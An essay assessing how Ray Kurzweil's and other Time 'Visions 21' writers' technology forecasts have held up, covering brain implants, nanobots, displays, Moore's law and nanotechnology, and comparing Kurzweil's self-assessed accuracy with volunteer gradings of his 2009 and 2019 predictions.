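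Healthy people have little reason yet to get an implant like Harrell's. Palin and colleagues (2019) tested 37,000 volunteers and found that people type about 36 words a minute on a phone, which is roughly as fast as Harrell's implant. A slightly quicker cursor would hardly justify brain surgery. The prediction of enhancing implants in the 2020s is not yet due, but three years is very little time to get from a first pivotal trial in paralysed patients to elective surgery.

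### Nanobots

Kurzweil (2006) expected robotic blood cells designed by Robert Freitas to arrive around 2020, but nobody has built one. Freitas's designs would let a person sprint for 15 minutes without taking a breath.

In December 2025, Marc Miskin's team at the University of Pennsylvania and David Blaauw's at the University of Michigan presented the closest machines so far to Kurzweil's nanobots. These robots carry a computer, sense temperature and swim on their own. Each measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, over 30,000 times the volume of a red blood cell and too large to pass through a capillary. Medical microrobots are simpler. Bradley Nelson's group at ETH Zurich has used magnets to steer drug-carrying capsules through the blood vessels of pigs, but equipment outside the animal does all the computing.

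An experiment at MIT comes closer to what Kurzweil had in mind. In 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The immune cells carried the devices to an inflamed spot in the brain, where the researchers used near-infrared light to power them and stimulate nearby neurons. So an injection can deliver working electronics to a brain without surgery. But these devices are little more than solar cells. They can't compute, record neural activity or communicate with one another, and Kurzweil's nanobots would have to do all three.

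Adding those abilities takes power. The Pennsylvania robots run on about 75 nanowatts, supplied by light, but a billion of them would need 75 watts, nearly four times what the whole brain uses, and all of it would end up as heat in the tissue. Wireless communication is also difficult, because an antenna works well only when its size is a fair fraction of the wavelength. For a machine the size of a blood cell, that means infrared light, most of which water absorbs within a fraction of a millimetre. The Pennsylvania robots instead signal a temperature by wiggling in a pattern that a camera records through a microscope.

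The nanobot predictions for 2029 and 2030 are not yet due, but it's hard to see how they could come true, because robots that can compute are still far too big and electronics that are small enough can do almost nothing.

Even if nanobots existed, it would take years to establish that they were safe. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the evidence on today's implants and found surgical complications, ageing materials, and people at risk of losing abilities they had come to depend on. Tu judged the groups too small and the follow-up too patchy to call any design generally safe. Synchron's Stentrode reaches the brain through a blood vessel, as nanobots would. In November 2026 Synchron stopped enrolling patients for its second-generation device because of a problem with the lead between the electrodes and the electronics. 虎嗅网 also pointed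 out that recording through a vessel wall limits the signal in a way that better software can't easily fix. Nanobots in capillaries would have the same limitation, and one that got stuck could block the blood supply.

### What to write to a neuron

Size, power, communication and safety are engineering problems, and surgeons can get around some of them by opening the skull. The weakest point in Kurzweil's scenario is how to know which signals to send to the brain once the electrodes are in place. In the same issue of Time, William Gibson guessed that the tricky part would be "turning data into something brain cells can understand" (Time).

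Reading brain signals is easier than writing them because it requires little understanding of what they mean. A patient tries to move a hand, software learns which patterns of firing go with which movement, and the patient watches the cursor and corrects it. Putting a fact into someone's head can't be done this way, because nobody knows what pattern of firing amounts to knowing that Paris is the capital of France, and the pattern probably differs from person to person. The best result so far is from Hampson and colleagues (2018), who recorded patterns from the memory centres of people with epilepsy and played them back during a memory test, improving scores by roughly a third. This strengthened memories the patients were already forming, but it did not add new ones, which is what Kurzweil wanted to do.

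Even two-way devices are mostly modest. In Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, the head of the German company Cortec describes what he believes is the first patient with a single implant that both stimulates the brain as therapy and lets the patient control a computer. That was in 2026, and the stimulation was meant to help the patient recover from a stroke.

### Artificial senses, headsets and glasses

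Sending signals into the nervous system works well only for the senses, where scientists know roughly what the signals mean. More than a million people have had cochlear implants, which turn sound into pulses on the hearing nerve. For sight, Holz and colleagues (2025) tested a chip under the retina in 38 people with a common cause of blindness, and 26 of the 32 who completed a year could see meaningfully better. The chip has 378 pixels, compared with about 23 million in Apple's Vision Pro, a removable headset. Kurzweil forecast that implants would supply virtual worlds as detailed as reality by 2030. That forecast is not yet due, but retinal implants with a few hundred pixels are far from that level of detail.

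Virtual reality has instead come through headsets, and fewer people want it than Kurzweil expected. In *The Human Machine Merger*, Kurzweil (2001) told graphics engineers that people would spend most of their time in virtual reality during this century. In 2025, only about 2% of users of Steam, the largest shop for PC games, had a headset connected. Synchron has let patients control a Vision Pro headset with its brain implant, BioWorld reported, but the pictures still reach the brain through the eyes.

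Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would use retinal displays, with the electronics hidden in their glasses and clothing, and would no longer have to hunt for a phone or notebook. This was false, and many people were buying their first smartphones that year. The fast wireless he predicted alongside the displays did reach most rich countries a few years later. Mojo Vision, the company that got furthest with a display in a contact lens, tried a prototype on its chief executive's eye in 2022 and stopped work on it in January 2023.

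Smart glasses have finally begun to sell. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025. Most had cameras and speakers but no display. The model with a display, launched that September for $799, showed a small picture to one eye. Wearers also still need a phone, the kind of device Kurzweil predicted would disappear.

### Kurzweil's dates now

Kurzweil has kept his main dates but pushed back his forecast for nanobots. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he still expects human-level AI by 2029 and, by 2045, a merger with AI that multiplies human intelligence. He had predicted nanobots by 2029 but now expects them in the 2030s, when they are to link the upper layers of the brain to computers in the cloud. He repeated this in a lecture at MIT in October 2025, where he compared the result to having a phone in your brain. A delay of up to ten years is small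 for a forecast made a quarter of a century ago, but it also means the forecast can't be proved wrong until the end of 2039.

The comparison with phones is part of an older argument that people have already begun to merge with their machines. In O'Keefe's *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), an interview for Fortune, Kurzweil called our devices "brain extenders" that are already part of us. This view has respectable philosophical support, since Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that if a man with memory loss relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory, the notebook is part of his mind. A phone does the notebook's job far better, and most people would feel its loss.

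But in *Dear PC*, the brain extenders were the nanobots. If using a phone counts as merging with technology, so does using a notebook, and people had merged with their technology thousands of years before Kurzweil predicted it.

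## Other forecasts in the series and Kurzweil's wider record

Kurzweil gave dates in his parallel essays, but most of the other Visions 21 writers didn't, so scoring their claims requires an extra rule. Time reminded readers in the science issue that the series looked about 25 years ahead, so 2025 can serve as the due date for any undated claim. This rule is hard on writers who had a longer span in mind. It is also stricter than the standard applied to Kurzweil, whose nanobot prediction would already count as false if it were held to 2025.

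### The technology issue

In his Time essay *What Will Replace Silicon?*, Michio Kaku asked whether silicon could sustain Moore's law beyond 2020. He worried that once the parts of a transistor shrank to about 0.1 micrometres, with insulating layers only a few atoms thick, electrons would leak across and short-circuit the chip. He cited the physicist Carver Mead, who thought the laws of physics might stop further shrinking by 2014, and an Intel engineer who had written that there were "no known solutions".

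Intel was selling chips with 90-nanometre features, just under Kaku's limit, by 2004, and in 2007 it switched to an insulator that leaks less. Kaku was right to expect trouble, but the doubling slowed rather than stopped, and it continued past both 2014 and 2020. The chip in NVIDIA's RTX 2080 Ti of 2018 has 18.6 billion transistors, and the one in the RTX 5090 of 2025 has 92.2 billion on almost the same area. That is a doubling about every 2.7 years, compared with the 18 months that Kaku gave as the usual pace.

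Kaku also judged correctly that optical, DNA, molecular and quantum computers were not close to replacing silicon, and none has replaced it since. Three years earlier he had been much bolder. According to Luu's *Futurist predictions*, which graded several well-known futurists, Kaku predicted in his 1997 book *Visions* that the microprocessor would be obsolete by 2020. Luu scored the part of the book he read at 3%. In the same book, Kaku called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous".

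Kaku was politer in his Time essay. He wrote that if Moore's law somehow continued, computers in 2050 would run "well beyond 500 trillion bytes per sec." and would be considerably smarter than people, as Kurzweil suggested. The number is oddly low. Doubling every 18 months for fifty years multiplies speed about ten billion times, which would take a one-gigahertz PC of 2000 to 20,000 times Kaku's figure. If a byte counts as one 8-bit calculation, the RTX 5080 graphics card came within about 10% of 500 trillion per second in 2025, and it is not smarter than people.

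Kaku reassured his readers that the collapse of Moore's law might be worth it if it kept them free from clever robots. So far, slower improvement in chips has done little to hold back AI. AI made its biggest advances during the slowdown because companies bought more chips.

In Time, William Gibson answered the question of brain implants with "Maybe", but "only once or twice, and probably not for very long". That is too vague to score as a forecast. About 160 people have had implants, but he presumably didn't mean "once or twice" as a count. His better idea was that hardware would come to resemble people faster than people came to resemble hardware. By 2025 this was true, because chatbots could pass for people in a short conversation, while implants were still for patients.

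Gibson also had a good reason for expecting it. He argued in Time that the extra intelligence would sit in the objects and networks around people, so they wouldn't need any of it inside their heads. His examples were a very smart fridge and a very smart toothbrush, neither of which has turned out as smart as he described. But his argument fits how most people use AI in 2026, through a phone connected to a data centre. Although he gave no numbers or dates, his essay is probably the best guide in the issue to what happened.

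Stewart Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, asked in an essay whether technology was moving too fast. The Long Now Foundation, which he co-founded, has since republished it. Cars and jets changed quickly at first and then settled down, because manufacturers came to earn more from reliability than from novelty. Brand thought computers, biotechnology and nanotechnology were different because each generation helps to build the next. He suggested that civilisation might need a "NOT-SO-FAST button", and could imagine several groups pressing it, including older customers tired of new gadgets, religious conservatives and single-issue voters. But he thought that if one country held back, another "would gladly take it up".

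In 2026 the calls to slow AI development came from people building the technology, a group Brand hadn't listed, although Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had made a similar plea in Wired two months before Brand's article. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which would slow the same loop Brand described. President Trump raised the difficulty Brand had described, accepting the idea of guardrails only if they didn't leave the US far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November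 2026).

Brand understood the politics very well, but his forecast was so broad that it's hard to think of a future that would have proved it wrong. He predicted a "dynamic middle", slower than optimists expect and faster than pessimists can stand, with some technologies racing ahead and others stalling.

Michael Lemonick's article asked whether tiny robots would build diamonds one atom at a time. According to the notice from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, Lemonick described a technology that might fight disease, clean up toxic waste and build skyscrapers, and he concluded: "One way or another, nanotechnology is coming." Nanotechnology is now used in the mRNA vaccines against Covid, where particles of fat about 100 nanometres wide carry the active ingredient. But nobody has built the robots in his headline, which would assemble things atom by atom and copy themselves.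 Without them, there have been no cheap skyscrapers, and the "nightmare scenario" in the accompanying diagram, where the robots multiply until they have used up the planet, has not happened.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks also wrote for the issue. In *Will Robots Rise Up And Demand Their Rights?*, he expected "multiple species of robots" over the next few decades, some of them household appliances and others that people would feel for and that might one day ask for rights. The appliances came quickly. Brooks's own company, iRobot, launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. In a recent post, Brooks listed molecular machines, Lemonick's subject, among technologies whose hype has passed.

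### Two questions from the science issue

Steven Pinker, who wrote about whether the mind would figure out the brain, nearly declined to make a forecast. He thought it foolish to predict that people would never understand how the brain gives rise to the mind, and "just as foolish to predict that we will". Neuroscientists could often say where in the brain something happened, he wrote, but they had no idea how a brain distinguishes "Burr slew Hamilton" from "Hamilton slew Burr". He had little doubt, though, that scientists would work out which brain events go with which experiences. They had not done so by 2025, when the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two leading theories of consciousness on 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories.

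Pinker also imagined a perfected scanner that could copy a mind into a chip but destroyed the brain it scanned. Today's brain-mapping teams slice up dead tissue, a method much closer to Pinker's scanner than to Kurzweil's nanobots.

The editor's letter in Time quoted Jeffrey Kluger, who wrote the article on living on Mars, as saying that the basic technology existed and "the only thing missing is a decision to go". President George W. Bush made such a decision in 2004, with the Moon as the first stop, but nobody has gone to Mars. In Kluger's defence, later presidents kept changing the plan.

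The table adds "too vague" to the five scores, for claims that no event could have settled.

| Author | Claim | Date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaku | Physics stops silicon chips from improving | 2014 ("may", after Mead) | Too vague; false without the "may" |
| Kaku | No substitute is close to replacing silicon | none (2025) | True |
| Kaku | Computers are considerably smarter than people, if Moore's law continues | 2050 | Not yet due |
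| Gibson | People plug chips into their brains | none (2025) | Too vague ("maybe") |
| Gibson | Hardware becomes like people sooner than people become like hardware | none (2025) | True |
| Gibson | People stop seeing computers as a separate kind of object | "our grandchildren" | Not yet due |
| Brand | Technology follows a middle course | none (2025) | Too vague |
| Lemonick | Nanotechnology arrives "one way or another" | none (2025) | Too vague; false for robots that build atom by atom |
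| Brooks | Several species of robot appear | "next few decades" | Not yet due, though the appliances exist |
| Pinker | Scientists learn which brain events go with which experiences | none (2025) | False |
| Kluger | Only a decision is missing for people to go to Mars | none (2025) | Too vague; nobody has gone |

### What it costs to be specific

By writing "may," Kaku avoided making a claim that could prove false. Luu left such statements in *Visions* unscored for that reason. A forecaster can also protect a record by predicting that dramatic things won't happen. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, mostly for taking the other side of other people's rash bets.

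Kurzweil made detailed forecasts, and each added detail made them less likely to be entirely right. Someone who is 80% sure of each of five independent details has a 33% chance of getting all five right (0.8^5). One of his forecasts for 2009 was that short-range wireless would replace the cables between the parts of a computer. A reader commenting on *Kurzweil's predictions*, a first check of his record by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, went through the five kinds of equipment involved and found him right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three. "Each added detail is a further burden of proof", the reader wrote. A vaguer forecast that computers would need fewer cables would easily have been judged correct, but it would have been less useful to anyone designing a computer.

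So judging forecasters by raw hit rate puts those who make the most informative predictions at a disadvantage, and Kurzweil deserves some credit for taking that risk. He also made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass as human by 2029, according to IEEE Spectrum. The rules call for two-hour interviews, so GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats doesn't settle the bet.

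Brooks has gone further in making his predictions easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh update.

### Kurzweil marks his own work

Around the time the essay appeared in *Time*, Kurzweil called his forecasting record "quite good" in the *Information Technology Symposium*. He counted the World Wide Web, the fall of the Soviet Union and sustained economic growth among his successes. As evidence of the growth, he cited the trillions of dollars that investors had added to the value of technology companies. Those companies lost most of that gain in the crash of the next two years.

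*The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Kurzweil published the year before the Time essay, describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in great detail, so its first set of predictions could be properly checked from 2010. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total.

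Kurzweil defended his predictions with three main arguments. He said critics picked out a handful of failures and ignored the rest, and one of them had listed five false predictions and only three accurate ones. He also argued that a miss of a year or two shouldn't count as a failure, because the book made its predictions by decade. Finally, he said critics read too much into his words. For instance, he had predicted that displays that project images onto the eye would exist, not that most people would own one, and NEC and the US Army had such displays by 2009.

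The complaint about selection is fair, and the only way to address it is to score every prediction. The point about decades is also reasonable. Kurzweil admitted that no telephone on sale in June 2009 could translate speech, but translation apps were popular by December, and it would be petty to mark him down for a six-month delay.

Kurzweil's interpretations of his predictions' wording are harder to accept. He defended the claim that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used" while citing analysts who expected the main kind to reach 6% of the market by 2015. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he got closer to that number by counting each core of a phone's processor as a separate computer.

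### The volunteers

Armstrong, who worked at the University of Oxford, wasn't satisfied with the existing ratings, so for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) he split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them. He recruited on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, and on a futurology page on Reddit. Nine of the eighteen people who signed up returned ratings. Each worked through the statements in a random order and marked them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle.

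Under the instructions, which Armstrong printed in a companion post, Kurzweil got two extra years, until 2011, and lost nothing for predictions that now look obvious. But the volunteers were not to give him the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous wording. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it.

Of the 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers for the book's 2019 predictions, and those fared considerably worse. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a reassessment twenty years after *The Singularity Is Near*, repeats the totals.

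| Who judged | What they judged | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

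The first two rows count predictions. The others count individual judgements, so a statement that several volunteers marked is counted several times in those rows. "Right" includes Kurzweil's "essentially correct" ratings and the volunteers' "weakly true" ratings.

### Why the scores disagree

Some of the gap comes from how people divide a book into separate predictions. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in January 2010 and 147 in October, and his score fell by eight points. Splitting a prediction can raise or lower the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, had marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil half credit even though nobody built the intelligent roads.

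How strictly the wording is read probably matters more. A forecaster knows what he meant by "common" and can usually find an example, but the volunteers had to go by what the word would have suggested in 1999. They may also have marked some correct predictions as false because they didn't know about a product that existed only in Japan or in the army.

Forecasters who grade their own work often report scores like 86%, but not always. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the professional futurist Andy Hines rated 66% of his own group's forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct. But the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, had by 2026 graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts and found only 33 full hits, or 48%. Its team writes each forecast so that others can check it, which leaves less to interpret afterwards. The comparison suggests that Kurzweil's loose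 wording was a bigger problem than his grading his own predictions.

Luu gave the lowest score, finding 7% of the predictions in a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts accurate. Luu attributes most of the misses to the assumption that growth would be exponential, or faster, in nearly every field. Kurzweil also rounded up, which made growth look quicker than it was. When he predicted that life expectancy would soon grow by more than a year every year, he put the current gain at almost half a year annually, but it was about 0.2 years in the US and 0.3 worldwide. *Dear PC* dated that prediction to 2010, and it was false. American life expectancy was 78.7 years in 2010 and 79.0 in 2024. His forecast of virtual assistants did better. From 2001 the American railway Amtrak had an automated telephone agent, Julie, which talked callers through train times in limited conversation of roughly the kind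 he had described.

These percentages don't show how well an ordinary well-informed person would have done. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". His readers asked what chance would mean here, and nobody had a good answer. China's rise as an economic power counted as a hit, but commenters disagreed about whether it was already obvious in 1999. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the book as one of five case studies in how to judge such forecasts.

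### Late, or wrong?

Kurzweil's admirers often say that he gets the direction right and the date wrong. Letters from Prometheus takes this view, and reports that many of the predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020. Armstrong had only passed the idea on as a suggestion. He proposed checking the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is always ten years early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he expects. These corrections would move the date for the Time essay's nanobots to 2040 and 2060, respectively.

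But no single correction fits the record well. In about 2020, one commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who had graded some of the predictions, noticed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but was generally much more accurate about software. Speech recognition and machine translation had arrived more or less as he described, while carbon nanotube chips showed no sign of arriving. Chatbots have since made the contrast much starker.

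The law of accelerating returns fits the economy as a whole less well. Letters from Prometheus uses productivity as the nearest thing to a general measure of technological progress, and finds that it grew by 112% in the US between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019. If progress in general were accelerating, productivity should have grown more in the second period. The figures stop before the current wave of AI, which could still reverse the trend, but they cover the first two decades of the century in which Kurzweil expected 20,000 years of progress.
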